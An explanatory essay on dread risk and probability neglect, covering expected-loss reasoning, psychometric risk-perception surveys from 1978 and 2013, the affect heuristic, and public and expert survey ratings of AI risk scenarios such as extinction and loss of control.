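# Dread Risk, Probability Neglect and Whether Bias Inflates the Fear of Catastrophe

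## What it means to say that fear of catastrophe is inflated

People do not fear hazards in proportion to the deaths they cause. The usual illustration is travel. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* puts deaths in United States civil aviation in 2024 at 321, none involving a scheduled commercial airline. The council counts 42,789 motor vehicle deaths in the same year. Americans travel far more by road than by air, so deaths per mile are a fairer comparison. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?*, which draws on Department of Transportation data, gives 0.53 deaths per 100 million passenger miles by car or truck in 2023, well over a hundred times the 0.003 by air.

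Public opinion shows no gap of that size, though people also fear flying less, relative to driving, than is popularly supposed. In February 2025 AP-NORC (2025), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 1,112 American adults how safe they thought various forms of transport were. Some 64 per cent called planes very or somewhat safe, and 63 per cent said so of cars. Opinion on planes was more divided, with 8 per cent calling them very unsafe, against 3 per cent for cars, and 28 per cent calling them very safe, against 17 per cent for cars. The timing probably affected the answers, because interviews began eight days after an Army helicopter and a plane collided near Washington, as AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025) explains. A year earlier only 3 per cent had called planes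 very unsafe. CBS News' *Most Americans say flying is safe, particularly those who do it often* reports that seven in ten called flying safe and larger majorities said so of driving, with people who never fly accounting for part of the difference.

Perhaps no one in these polls has made a mistake. At 2023 rates, the chance of dying on a 500-mile trip is about 1 in 380,000 by car and 1 in 67 million by air. A person who knows both figures can reasonably call both trips safe.

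The best-known argument that people make a predictable mistake here is Cass Sunstein's law journal article *Probability Neglect* (2002). Sunstein argued that under strong emotion people "tend to focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood", a pattern he called *probability neglect*. He drew his evidence from experiments with electric shocks and arsenic, and from public reactions to toxic waste, a pesticide and anthrax. On his account, large differences in probability often do change behaviour, but by much less than the standard theory of choice predicts. Neglect can also produce too little fear, when people treat a hazard as safe and stop thinking about a chance of harm that adds up over a lifetime. Press coverage extended this style of argument to artificial intelligence in September 2026, when Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*,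 quoted the risk analyst James Hammitt, who compared concern about AI with the fear of flying.

Psychologists use the term *dread risk* for the dimension of perceived risk that groups hazards people feel to be terrifying, uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many at once. A plane crash has most of those features, while an ordinary car crash has few. A second dimension, *unknown risk*, groups hazards that seem new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood. Dread is a feeling about a hazard, while probability neglect is a way of responding to its odds, so one can occur without the other. Somebody may dread nuclear war and still care a good deal whether its chance this year is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

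### Probability, severity and expected loss

A probability is a number from 0, for the impossible, to 1, for the certain. For car crashes it can stand for a frequency, such as the share of a population that dies on the roads in a year. For an event that can happen only once, it usually stands for a degree of belief: roughly, the odds at which a person would think a bet on the event fair. Severity is the size of the harm if it comes, in deaths, money or some other unit. Multiplying them gives the *expected loss*:

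expected loss = probability × severity

Suppose a thousand households each face a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 units of money this year. On average, one household loses 10,000 units, which comes to 10 units per household. This average is each household's expected loss.

The number of people exposed matters as much as the odds for each. Sunstein gives the case of a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, which means much less than one expected death if 100 people face it and 2,000 if 200 million do. An individual can sensibly ignore some hazards that a government should not. A catastrophe can also have the same expected loss as many separate risks while its deaths are spread very differently over time. If each of those 200 million people separately faces the risk every year, about 2,000 of them die each year, and everyone can see the toll. If a single event with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 would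 kill them all, the expected loss is still 2,000 deaths a year, but in almost every year nobody dies.

Expected loss is a benchmark for what a precaution is worth, but a reasonable person may pay more. A household that would lose its home along with its 10,000 units has good reason to pay more than 10 units to remove the danger. Economists call this risk aversion, and insurance companies depend on it because their premiums have to cover running costs as well as claims.

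### Belief, decision weight and badness

Now suppose that one of the households pays 100 to escape its 1-in-1,000 chance, ten times the expected loss. The excess could have entered through the *believed probability*, if the household thinks the loss likelier than it is. It could have entered through the *decision weight*, which is the influence a probability has on a choice and which can differ from the probability the person believes. Or it could have entered through the *badness* the household assigns to the outcome. In symbols, where p is the believed probability, w(p) its decision weight, L the loss and v(L) the badness assigned to it:

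payment = w(p) × v(L)

A household with a correct p, a weight equal to p, and a badness equal to L will pay exactly the expected loss. A tenfold inflation of any one of the three raises the payment to 100:

| | Believed probability | Decision weight | Badness assigned | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Belief inflated | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
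| Weight inflated | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Badness inflated | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |

An observer who sees only the payment of 100 cannot tell which row the household belongs to. It may belong to none of them, because slightly more than doubling all three quantities also raises the payment tenfold. Distortions can also cancel out. Someone who believes the loss is ten times likelier than it is, but gives that belief a tenth of its proper influence, will pay 10, the same as someone with no distortions.

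The household that pays 100 may not have made a mistake. It may live on a flood plain and know that its own odds are above average, closer to 1 in 100. Or losing 10,000 might lead to eviction and then the loss of a job, which would make 100,000 a fair measure of the damage.

Sunstein describes people who take the train or stay at home after a plane crash that many attribute to terrorism. Some of them accept, correctly, that the risk is tiny, but refuse to fly partly because they expect to be frightened on board. That fear would make the journey worse for them. Sunstein concludes that the fear can be irrational while the decision not to fly is rational for someone stuck with the fear. Whether such people overreact depends on whether their fear counts as part of the outcome.

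Belief and decision weight are also easy to confuse. People often judge how likely something is by how readily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. After a week of news about a crash, this habit can raise a person's estimate of how likely a crash is. With probability neglect, the person may have the right estimate but give it hardly any weight. Sunstein thinks the distinction is clear in theory but hard to draw in practice. He suggests that availability is the less likely explanation when people have received good information about the odds and disregarded it. Supplying the correct probability can repair a mistaken belief, but it does little for somebody who was not using the probability in the first place.

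Researchers learn more by changing one quantity and seeing how the amount people will pay changes. Sunstein imagines people who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900. The expected loss is only 90 cents, but he allows that they may simply be risk-averse. They would have to be extraordinarily risk-averse, since on the standard theory losing $900 must be at least 1,000 times as bad for them as losing $100. He sees a serious problem if they would pay the same $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same loss. If $100 is the most they would pay in both cases, losing $900 must be both exactly 1,000 times and exactly 100,000 times as bad as losing $100. No valuation of the loss fits both answers, so they must be mishandling the probabilities, provided they believed the odds they were given.

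That kind of inconsistency shows that people neglect probability, but not that their fear is inflated. A person might pay 50 to escape a loss of 10,000, whatever the odds. At odds of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 10, so the person pays five times too much. At odds of 1 in 50, the expected loss is 200, and the same payment is only a quarter of it. Insensitivity to probability leads to overreaction when the probability really is small, and people who disagree about a catastrophe often disagree about whether it is.

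### Bias and the standard of correctness

A bias is a systematic error, meaning that the errors in a set of judgements tend to go in the same direction instead of averaging out. Anyone who calls a judgement biased therefore needs a standard for what the correct judgement would have been.

Researchers can check beliefs about car crashes against death statistics. The National Safety Council's figures for 2024 work out at 12.6 deaths per 100,000 people, or about 1 in 7,900. In a count of more than 40,000 deaths, chance alone produces swings of only about half of one per cent, so a researcher can ask people to estimate the rate and mark their answers right or wrong. Estimates of personal risk are harder to mark, since a sober and experienced driver faces less risk than the average. The risk of an airline crash is also harder to measure. Scheduled airlines had no deaths in the United States in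 2024, but the collision near Washington came four weeks into 2025. An estimate based only on 2024 would be zero and one based only on the following month would be frighteningly high, so a decent estimate needs data from decades of flights.

For an event that has never happened, there is no established rate to check estimates against, and its absence so far is weaker evidence than it looks. If the yearly chance of a disaster is constant, ten years without one are compatible, at the conventional 95 per cent confidence level, with any yearly chance up to about 26 per cent. A hundred years without one are compatible with any chance up to about 3 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent a year may be badly wrong, but neither record is enough to show it.

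Expert judgement often serves as a substitute. Sunstein relies on it because he thinks experts attend to probability in a way ordinary people do not, though he grants that experts have their own biases and are often wrong. A gap between public and expert estimates shows that the two groups disagree, but it measures public error only if the experts are right. That assumption is much safer for car crashes, which experts can count, than for a disaster without precedent.

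Sunstein also limits his charge. He thinks it reasonable to follow the *maximin* rule under what economists call uncertainty as distinct from risk, when nobody can assign probabilities. The rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Fixing on the worst case is still a mistake when the odds are known to be low. He makes a second exception in a footnote, where he says that governments should not generally spend heavily against harms that will almost certainly never occur, but that the expense might be worthwhile for large-scale catastrophes such as biological terrorism. These are large concessions, because many of the catastrophes people argue about would qualify under one or the other. Maximin has its own trouble, however, when every option has a terrible worst case. Sunstein makes a similar objection to the precautionary principle, the rule that society should hold back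 from an activity until evidence shows it to be safe. He argues that this rule forbids everything when both action and inaction carry risks.

Decision weights are judged against a theory rather than against facts. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, requires a probability to influence a choice in proportion to its size, and researchers can test whether it does without knowing how likely any real disaster is. Badness is the most disputed of the three. Some scholars hold that ordinary people have a "rival rationality", in which it matters whether people chose a risk, whether they can control it, whether it falls unfairly on the poor and how much they dread it, while experts count only deaths. Sunstein accepts part of this but doubts that it explains most of the disagreement, and he attributes much of the public's extra concern about sharks, nuclear power and terrorism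 to probability neglect. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about what people value when the odds are held fixed, which comparing fear with death tolls cannot provide.

### What each kind of study measures

In rating surveys, researchers ask people to score hazards on scales such as riskiness, dread and familiarity. The answers mix beliefs about how likely a harm is with judgments of how bad it would be, because "risky" can mean likely, terrible or both. The terms "safe" and "unsafe" used in polls are no clearer. Valuation studies come closest to isolating judgments of badness, because the researcher fixes the number of deaths, or the size of the risk, and finds out whether people would give up more to prevent deaths from one cause than from another.

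Choice experiments with frightening outcomes and gambling experiments with money mainly measure decision weight. The experimenter tells participants the probability, which fixes their belief to the extent that they accept the number, and then varies it to see how much their choices change. When participants instead have to learn the odds from repeated outcomes, belief and weight are again hard to separate.

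Insurance experiments with stated odds belong with the gambling studies, but real insurance purchases do not, because each decision combines how likely the buyer thinks a loss is, how much weight they give that probability and how bad they think the loss would be. The payment of 100 combined the same three factors. They are also hard to separate in behaviour after terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents, although investigators can count some of the harm that avoidance causes, such as road deaths among people who stopped flying.

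Numerical forecasts measure belief directly, because a person states a probability. If the event is of a kind that recurs, researchers can later check these probabilities against the outcomes. Past warnings are also evidence of what the people who issued them believed. Whether the harm arrived is an imperfect test of a warning, because people who heed it may prevent the harm. The absence of a disaster is therefore not enough to prove that the fear of it was exaggerated.

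## Rating surveys: why some hazards feel riskier than their death tolls

Psychologists began asking people to rate hazards partly because engineers were asking how safe a technology has to be before society accepts it. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, looked for an answer in public statistics. He assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity by trial and error, so the risks people already lived with would reveal the risks they were willing to accept. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report his two main conclusions in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. He concluded that the risk people accept from an activity rises with roughly the cube of its benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit can carry eight times the risk. He also concluded that, for equal benefits, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk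 from something they choose to do, such as skiing, as from something imposed on them, such as food preservatives.

Starr's assumption is easy to doubt. People may put up with a hazard because they have never heard of it or cannot remove it. In either case their behaviour is poor evidence of what they want, so the obvious alternative was to ask them.

### The 1978 survey

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues did so in *How Safe is Safe Enough?* (1978). Their 76 respondents were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. The survey covered 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and power mowers to handguns, surgery and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey with nearly the same instructions in *What makes risk acceptable* (2016), so their account shows what the original respondents had to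 do.

One group judged only the benefits of each item to society, and another judged only the risks. The risk group was told to consider the chance of dying from each item. They ranked the 30 items, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item scored 20 was twice as risky as one scored 10. All participants then judged whether each item's risk was acceptable and, if not, by what factor it was too high or lower than it needed to be.

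Finally, participants rated each risk from 1 to 7 on nine qualities: whether people take it voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed know the risk, how well science knows it, whether skill or care can prevent the harm, whether the risk is new or old, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at a gut level, and how likely it is to be fatal if something goes wrong.

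The respondents thought half of the risks should be lower. They saw little relation between an activity's current risk and its benefit, but once the researchers adjusted each risk to the level respondents would accept, the two rose together. The correlation was 0.42 among people who had judged risks and 0.31 among those who had judged benefits. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) This weakly supports Starr's claim about benefits. There was less support for his claim about voluntary risk. Voluntariness correlated with judged risk at only 0.08, compared with 0.64 for dread and a similar figure for the likelihood of a fatal outcome. The low figure does not refute Starr, because he was writing about the risks people accept rather than the risks they perceive. But Slovic and colleagues concluded from this and later surveys that familiarity, control, catastrophic potential,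 fairness and knowledge also affect what people will accept.

### From nine ratings to two dimensions

The 1978 survey became the model for the *psychometric paradigm*, in which researchers have people rate many hazards on many qualities and then use factor analysis to find the few dimensions that summarise the ratings.

The researcher first averages each hazard's ratings on each quality, which gives a table of 30 rows and nine columns, and then correlates every pair of columns, 36 in all. Many of the correlations are high, so the nine averages for each hazard contain a lot of repetition. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, dread and fatality correlate at 0.75, and hazards that people face voluntarily are mostly ones they think they can control.

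To remove the repetition, the researcher rescales each of the nine columns to a variance of 1, for a total of 9, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of that total as possible. This is the first factor. The second is the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the remainder as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. The correlation between a quality and a factor is called a loading, and the variance a factor accounts for is the sum of its nine squared loadings. In the 2013 data that Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed, the first factor accounts for 4.23 of the 9, or 47 per cent, and the second for 3.31, or 37 per cent. A third would have added only 6 per cent, so they stopped at two. In 1978 the first two shares were 59 and 21 per cent.

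| A high score means the risk is | 1978, factor 1 | 1978, factor 2 | 2013, factor 1 | 2013, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
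| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Researchers name the factors themselves, based on which qualities load on each. In 2013 the pattern was fairly clean. Delay, newness and lack of knowledge loaded on the first factor, unknown risk, while dread, catastrophe and lack of control loaded on the second, dread risk. The pattern was messier in the 1978 study that introduced this familiar pair. Nearly every quality except fatality loaded on the first factor, including dread itself, and Fischhoff's team called the two factors "technological risk" and "severity".

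Once every hazard has a score on each factor, the researcher can plot it on a map. Slovic published the best-known such map in 1987. By then the dread axis also covered lack of control and an unequal distribution of risks and benefits, and the unknown axis covered effects that people cannot observe. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic and colleagues give examples from each quarter of such a map. Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology score high on both factors. Nerve gas, dams, coal mining and commercial aviation score high on dread but are well understood. Microwave ovens, antibiotics and water chlorination seem obscure but arouse little dread. Bicycles, cars and power mowers score low on both.

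This procedure doesn't use the riskiness scores, so a separate test is needed to show whether a hazard's place on the map predicts how risky people think it is. Slovic and colleagues singled out the dread factor. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier lay people thought the hazard was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

### What changed by 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the answers of the 75 who were evidently reading the instructions. Of these, 33 judged risks and 42 judged benefits. Their rankings of the 30 items were close to those from 1978, with rank correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit.

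| Hazard | Judged risk | Judged benefit | Dread (1–7) | Catastrophic (1–7) | Controllable (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 26 | 4.36 | 4.04 | 4.92 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 58 | 5.28 | 5.97 | 2.19 |
| Smoking | 56 | 13 | 2.69 | 2.36 | 5.03 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 60 | 2.56 | 4.10 | 4.41 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 51 | 4.49 | 6.00 | 2.68 |
| X-rays | 20 | 44 | 2.49 | 2.01 | 3.52 |

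Respondents rated nuclear power riskier than motor vehicles, which kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. But they rated commercial aviation much less risky than motor vehicles, even though aviation ranked second among the 30 items on the dread factor. Despite that dread, they evidently recognized that cars kill more people than airliners do.

The two factors together account for 60 per cent of the variation in average judged risk. A one-unit rise in dread goes with about 4.4 more points of risk, and a one-unit rise in unknown risk with about 4.5 fewer. The hazards people thought riskiest were therefore mostly well-understood ones, such as handguns, smoking and firefighting. That counts against the claim that people overrate whatever is unfamiliar, at least for a list of mostly old technologies. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine qualities separately, dread had no significant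 effect of its own, and controllable hazards came out as riskier than uncontrollable ones. Nine overlapping predictors are a lot for 30 hazards, so their separate coefficients deserve little weight.

People did not reliably demand more action on the hazards they judged riskier, either. In 1978 they wanted the largest reductions for the hazards they thought riskiest, but in 2013 that relation was not statistically significant. The 33 people who had judged risks wanted motor vehicles to be about eight times safer and nuclear power two and a half times safer, but wanted almost no change for handguns. These factors look unstable, though, because the same group wanted skiing to be twelve times safer.

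A hazard's ratings can also change over time. Nuclear power was an outlier on both factors in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of 30 on unknown risk. News can also change ratings more quickly. In *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, McDaniels (1988) surveyed a small sample just before and just after the reactor accident. Dread of nuclear power rose, but people also rated its risks as better known and less severe.

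### Averages and individuals

All of these results describe averages. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, recruited 382 people online, enough to look at individuals as well. They changed the list to 24 items, nine of them tied to newer worries such as global warming and fake news. They found the same two factors in the averaged data, but only modest support for them in the individual data.

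Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, had long made this criticism of the psychometric paradigm: averaging makes the model look as if it explains far more about people's judgements than it does. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a part everyone shares, which depends only on the hazard, and a personal part, which differs from one respondent to the next. Let the shared parts of dread and riskiness each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.9 across hazards. Let the personal parts each have a variance of 3 and be unrelated to one another. Then:

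correlation for single ratings = 0.9 / (1 + 3) ≈ 0.23

correlation for averages over 75 people = 0.9 / (1 + 3/75) ≈ 0.87

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. Here dread accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in individual risk ratings and 75 per cent in average ratings, although both figures come from the same answers.

Real data show a gap too. Slovic and colleagues reanalysed the ratings of 95 lay people to see, for each of 30 hazards, whether those who rated it high on some quality also thought it riskier than other people did. For six of the nine qualities, they generally did not. The average correlation between catastrophic potential and perceived risk was 0.11. The correlation for dread reached 0.20 for 13 hazards, but a correlation of that size accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation. The correlation for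 the likelihood of a fatal outcome reached 0.20 for 22 hazards. The researchers called these results "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals.

They replied that part of the personal variation is error, which averaging removes, because people make careless ratings and some use the ends of a scale more freely than others. Agreement among respondents also hides relations. If every respondent gives nuclear power the top score for dread, dread cannot correlate with anything across respondents, even if it is the reason they all think nuclear power risky. One remedy is to survey people who disagree. Gardner and colleagues did this in 1982 with 367 respondents, including environmentalists from the Sierra Club, carwash attendants, Rotary Club members and nuclear engineers. Slovic and colleagues report that this survey found many of the same relations across individuals that earlier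 surveys had found across hazards.

The reply is good at explaining why a population rates nuclear power as riskier than X-rays. It is much weaker support for the claim that a particular person thinks a catastrophe likely *because* they dread it. A correlation between dread and judged risk, whether or not the ratings are averaged, would also appear if people dreaded the things they had already judged likely to kill them.

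Another limitation is that the researchers choose the nine qualities. When Johnson and Tversky instead asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, they got different results, with homicide close to war and terrorism despite its very different ratings. Slovic and colleagues accepted that there is "no universal cognitive map" of risk.

### Few deaths in a normal year, many in a disastrous one

The belief that the public has its probabilities wrong rests partly on a comparison with experts. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked League members, college students, members of a business and professional club, and experts to rate the risk of the 30 hazards. The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The business group ranked it eighth, and the experts much lower. The researchers also found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25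 of the hazards. The experts' risk ratings correlated with these estimates at 0.92, so they seem to have taken "risk" to mean yearly deaths. The correlations for the three lay groups were between 0.50 and 0.62.

To check whether lay people were wrong about the death tolls, the researchers asked them to estimate how many people each hazard killed in an average year. The respondents' estimates for nuclear power were low and roughly matched the technical estimates, but many of the same people rated it the riskiest hazard on the list. A mistaken belief about deaths in ordinary years could not explain that rating.

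*Rating the Risks* concluded that the potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's risk rating and its death toll in a normal year. The researchers asked respondents how many times higher the toll would be in a disastrous year, then multiplied this by each person's estimate for an average year. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, a United States government assessment published in 1975, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. It put the odds against such an accident at about 2,000,000 to 1 in a given year with 100 reactors running.

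The respondents in that exercise did not give a probability for the disastrous year. Three people might each think that 100,000 people would die in it but disagree about how likely it is. If the first puts its yearly chance at 1 in 2,000,000, the expected loss is one death every 20 years. If the second puts it at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 100 deaths a year, and if the third puts it at 1 in 50, it is 2,000 a year. All three would give the same answers about average and disastrous years, and all three might rate nuclear power as very risky. The first might do so because a single event that kills 100,000 people seems worse to them than the same number of deaths spread over many years. (Valuation studies examine whether people keep that preference when asked to trade lives.) Their high rating would then come from how bad they consider the outcome, and their probability could be exactly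 right, so a high rating does not prove that someone has the probability wrong.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that opponents of nuclear power thought a serious reactor accident was likely within their lifetimes, with a possible toll of hundreds of thousands or even millions. This belief concerned probability as well as severity, and it was far from the technical estimates. But it is hard to show how much of the difference was public error. An official review of the Reactor Safety Study had concluded that the study understated its uncertainty, though the reviewers could not say by how much. John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, argued that the chance of a serious mistake in such a complicated analysis was large enough to make its tiny probabilities meaningless.

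To illustrate Holdren's point, suppose an analysis puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 2,000,000, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysts missed something and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 95,000, roughly twenty times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A person who doubts the analysts can therefore reasonably put the chance of an accident much higher than they do. For this sort of reason, Slovic and colleagues thought public fears of nuclear power were not irrational, but they also suspected that heavy media coverage and the association with nuclear war had made accidents too easy to imagine. They did not claim to know which side was closer to the truth.

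Strong reactions to small accidents raise a similar problem. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor killed nobody at the time, but it transformed the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people treat some accidents as signals. People learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice, but a crash caused by bad steering design in a new car is bad news for everyone who drives that model. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* describes a survey in which 78 students rated, for 30 hazards, how far an accident with one or two deaths would serve as a warning of similar or worse ones. The ratings correlated at 0.58 with the dread factor, 0.71 with the unknown factor and 0.92 with the two combined. They also correlated at 0.94 with how serious the students thought such an accident would be, holding the number of deaths constant. If a small accident is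 evidence that engineers misunderstand a technology, a large rise in concern is the right response. Judging whether it is requires knowledge of the technology, which a survey cannot supply.

In *Risk*, a guide for a committee of the National Research Council, Fischhoff went further and rejected the usual contrast between the "actual" risk that experts measure and the "perceived" risk that the public feels. He thought experts and lay people are often solving different problems. The ratings support his view to the extent that experts answered a question about yearly deaths while the public answered a broader one. But if the two groups give different probabilities for the same event, at least one of them is wrong.

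### The affect heuristic

Dread could still distort beliefs. The best evidence that feelings do so is that people who rate a technology as riskier tend to rate it as less beneficial. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey had each participant rate both risks and benefits, and found that this inverse relation was very strong within individuals. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relation, but they compared average ratings, with one group rating the risks and another the benefits. Averages can hide the pattern because people differ. In a 1983 study by Tiemann and Tiemann, some respondents were "polarised" and saw beneficial activities as safe, while others saw certain activities as both dangerous and highly beneficial.

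The inverse relation is odd because societies tend to keep a dangerous technology only when it is useful. Among technologies in use, risk and benefit should if anything rise together, as Starr thought. In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues proposed an explanation called the *affect heuristic*, in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing by their overall good or bad feeling about it. Somebody who dislikes nuclear power will then judge it dangerous and not very useful, without having weighed either question separately.

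Finucane's team tested this in two ways. They hurried some participants, expecting people with less time to think to rely more on feeling, and the inverse relation became stronger. In a second experiment, they told participants about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, for example that its benefits were high. Information about either one tended to shift judgements of the other in the opposite direction. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters controlled what changed. A participant who reasoned as Starr did would have shifted their judgement the other way, inferring that a technology in use despite high risks must be very useful. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended the experiment, and its title describes the pattern Finucane's team found.

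If feelings do influence how people judge risk, they can raise or lower the estimate. *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) reports that people rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as riskier than most radiation experts do, but rate medical X-rays and naturally occurring radon gas as less risky. All four hazards involve radiation, so knowledge of radiation cannot be the whole explanation. The article points to trust in the people who manage a technology and to the benefits people personally get from it. A patient who trusts a doctor and wants a diagnosis has reasons to feel well disposed towards an X-ray machine, but those reasons do not affect the radiation dose.

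## Rating surveys of artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence plausibly belongs near nuclear power on the map of dread and unknown risk. It is new, few people understand how it works, most have no say in its development, and some of the people building it think it could kill everyone. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, call AI a typical case of a hazard high in novelty and low in perceived control. But they did not ask anyone to rate AI on those two qualities, and without such ratings its place on the map is a plausible guess.

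Researchers who apply the psychometric method to AI have tended to ask about the risks and benefits of particular uses. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate familiar applications for their risk and value to society. To the researchers' surprise, people rated medical applications, such as assisted surgery, as the riskiest. Few studies deal with catastrophic AI. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, was almost absent from the empirical studies.

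The most useful exception is a German survey, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). It gave 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI researchers each a random 15 of 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, one of which was that it "destroys humanity". Participants rated on six-point scales how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true. Brauner and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

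| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts | Value: public | Value: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 | −43 | −81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 | −46 | −51 |
| determines warfare | 24 | 40 | 66 | 72 | −51 | −45 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | 67 | 65 | −51 | −67 |
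| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 | −66 | −92 |
| improves our health | 20 | 69 | 5 | −19 | 24 | 56 |

If dread and unfamiliarity drive concern about AI, people should worry most about the most catastrophic outcomes, and those who know AI well should think it less risky than those who do not.

### Extinction and everyday harms

The German ratings do not fit the prediction about catastrophe. Members of the public gave 27 of the other 70 scenarios a higher risk score than they gave the destruction of humanity. Criminal misuse, surveillance of private life and warfare received the highest scores.

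Respondents do not seem to have generally marked down the risk of scenarios they thought unlikely, though they may have done so for extinction. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which analyses the same public sample, reports a statistically insignificant correlation of only 0.15 between the rated likelihood and risk of the 71 scenarios.

The value scores are stranger. Respondents were told to assume that the scenario had come true, so its likelihood should not have mattered. Yet the public scored the destruction of humanity at −43, milder than their scores for criminal misuse and surveillance, and the experts also thought criminal misuse worse. It is hard to believe that many of them would, on reflection, choose extinction over more crime. One reason for the scores may be that people did not compare the two, since each respondent rated 15 scenarios and only about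 one in 24 rated both. Brauner and colleagues also concede that such brief scenarios capture quick feelings more than careful thought. But that makes the result harder for the dread account to explain, because quick feelings are supposed to magnify catastrophes. Here they seem to have magnified crime and surveillance, which are much easier to picture.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, separated likelihood from severity more carefully. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, all in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, others read about benefits, and a control group read none. In the last experiment, 4,800 Americans then rated, from 1 to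 10, how likely each of the three kinds of outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

Participants rated existential harms as clearly less likely than present ones and thought AI less capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two as about equal. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people worry much more about AI's present harms than about extinction. In the payment formula, this difference in worry comes from believed probability. Participants attended to how likely each outcome was, which is the opposite of what probability neglect predicts.

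The equal impact scores are as odd as the German value scores, since human extinction would end every job and cause every other harm too. The ten-point scale may partly explain this, because someone who has given mass unemployment an 8 can score extinction only two points higher. But if these scores are wrong about how bad extinction would be, they are too low.

Reading headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, although critics of such coverage had feared it would. In these experiments, the headlines did not shift beliefs enough to make catastrophe people's main concern.

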